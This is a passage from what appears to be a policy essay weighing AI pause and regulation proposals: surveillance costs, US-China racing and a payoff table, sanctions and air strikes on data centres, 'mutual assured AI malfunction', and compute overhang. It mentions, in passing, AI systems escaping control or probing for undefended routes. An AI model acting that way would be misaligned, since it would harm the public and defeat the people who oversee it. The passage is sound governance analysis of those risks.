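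Without limits, AI could also lead to tyranny if one company or government got far enough ahead to seize power. Carlsmith points out that a slowdown would give everyone else time to prepare. The objection is therefore strong against strict worldwide control with no end date, but weak against reporting and testing. Even *Draconian measures* accepts some export controls and rules that make sellers check who their customers are.

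### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

Bostrom made the best-known argument for far-reaching surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been good or mixed, but someone may one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs need rare materials that governments can guard. If people could have made them from glass, metal and a battery, a single angry person could have destroyed a city. If only one person in a million wanted to do that, there would be about 8,200 such people today.

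Punishing such people afterwards would be too late, so the state would have to stop every one of them in advance. Bostrom describes an extreme way to do this: everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers check anything suspicious. At his illustrative price of $140 per person, monitoring everyone alive today would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that such a system could make tyranny easier.

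The problem is wider than AI. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, says it recurs because deeper knowledge keeps giving people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. But a dangerous AI model that anyone could train cheaply would fit Bostrom's description well. *Would concentration of power be bad* argues that, because training is getting cheaper, the more governments let dangerous abilities spread early on, the more invasive and less effective later enforcement becomes. This is an argument for monitoring a few large data centres now to avoid having to monitor millions of homes.

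Critics such as the philosopher Émile Torres have attacked Bostrom for taking seriously the idea of monitoring everyone on Earth. A practical objection is that a system able to stop any plot to destroy the world could also stop any attempt to remove its rulers. Howard suggests defending vulnerable places instead. He says making every DNA printer safe would be a big job, but much smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. This approach could work well against criminals who need particular equipment, but less well against an AI system that can look for an undefended route.

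The surveillance a limit requires depends on what it restricts. Howard quotes Yonadav Shavit, who studied how to monitor training through the chips, as saying that complete enforcement would mean policing people's personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard thinks enforcement would have to go that far, because gamers could pool their computers over the internet. His concern is premature while volunteer training runs are about a thousandth the size of the largest commercial one, but a limit that is lowered every year would eventually cover them.

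A ban on research would be even more intrusive. Inspectors can monitor chips mainly by watching buildings and equipment, but they would have to watch what people write and discuss to be confident that nobody is secretly improving training methods. Carlsmith calls this surveillance "extremely scary", but he thinks a large group of countries could rely on chip controls alone for at least a few years. The surveillance objection therefore applies mainly to research bans and to limits meant to last for decades.

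### Would limits hand the lead to China?

President Trump's main objection is that slowing down would help China. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump accepted that some regulation was needed but said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen". According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump and his allies dismiss the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving.

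China has much less computing power than the United States. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters, about 75% of the capacity was in the United States and 15% in China, though the survey covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. If better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given capability sixfold a year, a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power would be about 11 months behind. Amodei gives a similar estimate of the American lead, 6 to 12 months.

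A pause would not transfer any chips to China, so American companies could resume with the same advantage in hardware. If they went at half speed while Chinese companies did not slow down, a lead of 6 to 12 months would last one to two years, or longer if, as Lifland and colleagues expect, Chinese companies had fewer new American models to copy. *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore pace progress on its own. The United States probably could for a year or so.

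A country can regulate AI without falling behind its rivals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI rules, which include mandatory registration and testing of models, as the most extensive and detailed in the world. It finds that they have not dramatically slowed innovation. The argument that regulation would let China win is therefore weak against regulation in general, but it is a serious objection to a long American ban that China doesn't join.

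If authoritarian governments gained permanent military and economic dominance through AI, the result could be about as bad as other outcomes that safety researchers want to prevent. Even an agreed pause could give democracies' rivals time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit these dangers.

He also rejects the common assumption that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by racing whatever the other does. His example gives the following risks of extinction.

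| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 10%, shared influence | 60%, rival leads |
| Country races | 50%, country leads | 50–60%, winner leads |

If the rival races, racing is the better choice, because winning brings both a lower risk and more influence. If the rival goes slowly, the answer depends on how bad a world led by the rival would be. Suppose a government values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at *v*, and shared influence halfway between the last two. Going slowly is then better if

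0.9 × (1 + *v*) / 2 > 0.5 × 1

This is true whenever *v* is greater than one ninth. A government would have a reason to race against a rival that had slowed down only if it thought a rival-led world was barely better than extinction. For most other values, each side does best by copying the other, so trust matters a great deal, and a government that publicly predicts betrayal may cause it.

The numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends on both governments believing in the danger. Carlsmith notes that a leader who doesn't believe in it may race regardless of what others do. Trump's remark about things that won't happen suggests this is a real obstacle.

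### What the two governments have agreed

Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that time was the scarcest resource for keeping AI under control, and that the two countries could start to create more of it together. The summit did not go that far. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed on a channel for dealing with AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, but made no major breakthroughs. By early October, Trump was turning down calls for closer cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). China has promoted cooperation but, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), rejects the idea that AI governance is a contest China must be kept from winning.

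In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the US-China dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI. The dialogue involved no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

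An incident channel could be very useful if an AI system escaped, and officials who compare tests may come to agree on the danger. But a treaty on training runs would need inspections and a common ceiling, and the two governments have announced neither. Racing on without an agreement is also dangerous. Lawfare warns that the country that came second could be annihilated in a war against an opponent with unassailable AI-powered forces. A country that expected to lose might therefore attack before the race was over.

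### Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

To punish a country that refused to join, treaty members could deny it chips and the machines that make them, as the United States already partly does to China. This should work well against most countries as long as a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. China is the hard case because it makes its own AI chips and has nuclear weapons.

In his 2023 Time article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an unauthorised data centre by air strike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He later explained that he meant conventional attacks by states enforcing an agreement, not a nuclear first strike. He takes this position because he believes superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

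Someone with a lower estimate of extinction risk should reach a different conclusion. A 5% chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people means 50 million expected deaths, about the same as a 0.6 percentage point increase in extinction risk. Destroying one data centre would have to lower extinction risk by at least that much to justify that chance of war, and the owner might be able to rebuild within a year or two.

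An attack can also make the target more determined. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, before it began operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq responded by starting a secret weapons programme. A country whose data centre was bombed could similarly divide its next training run among many hidden sites, some of them in cities.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang made a different proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think the great powers will deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI, much as they deter each other from using nuclear weapons. If one country came close to dominance, its rivals could sabotage the project with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang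 call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", and they recommend building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

One advantage of the proposal is that it needs no treaty or world regulator. But rivals would have to know when a project was getting close, and the computation used in training is a poor guide to that, as Anthropic's disclosure showed. Carlsmith finds the arrangement "dangerously unstable", partly because it would stop working if countries learned to defend their projects against sabotage. He does see a role for using force as a last resort to back up an agreement, and suggests that countries could build approved data centres where others could destroy them if cooperation broke down. Each side would then have less reason to fear that the other would suddenly throw out the inspectors.

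The objection is strongest against forcing a worldwide ban on an unwilling nuclear power. A treaty that both great powers wanted would still carry some danger if it collapsed. The objection is no reason to reject a national law, which a government can enforce through its own courts.

### What happens when a pause ends?

The sudden jump in capabilities that Larsen and colleagues fear could be large, because during a pause companies could keep buying chips as well as improving their methods. If both continued at recent rates, the largest possible run would grow fivefold a year and each operation would become six times as useful. After a two-year pause, a company could in effect use

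5² × 6² = 900

times as much computing power as before. Without the pause it would have reached the same level by the same date, but through several generations of models that researchers could have studied along the way. The pause would give them two more years with existing models, followed by a much larger jump. Carlsmith lists this build-up, which he calls an "overhang", among the ways a slowdown could harm a society that hadn't had time to adapt.

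Regulators could make the jump smaller by lowering the ceiling during the pause as methods improved, then raising it in steps and testing the models at each step. Limits on chip production or research would also reduce the build-up, but would harm privacy and freedom in the ways described above. Leicht (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026) thinks it would be a blunder to stop AI and later resume in a worse position, but sees more promise in choosing a speed that institutions can handle.

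A pause also helps those who ignore it. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in just over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, both would catch up in little more than half the time. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a real pause, because fewer people would work on them, with fewer chips. But a pause that lasted too long could end with the least cautious developer in the lead. Carlsmith therefore prefers rules that stay in force as AI advances, with a new safety check at each stage, to a single pause after which the race resumes.

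Waiting also leaves people exposed to other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which a safe superintelligence might reduce. Carlsmith uses a rough figure of 0.1% a year for these, so a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk even if AI research stopped. He thinks the benefits of the first few years of safety research would easily outweigh that risk, but he criticises supporters of a pause who would demand something close to proof of safety before lifting it.

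Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, thinks people worry far too much about stopping AI development for too long. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the stakes of overregulation are minuscule compared with those of underregulation, and that society is unlikely to forget about a technology as valuable as AI. This is a good answer to the fear that people would become too timid to start again, but it doesn't address the risk that whoever controls the chips restarts AI development for their own use and keeps everyone else under the ban.
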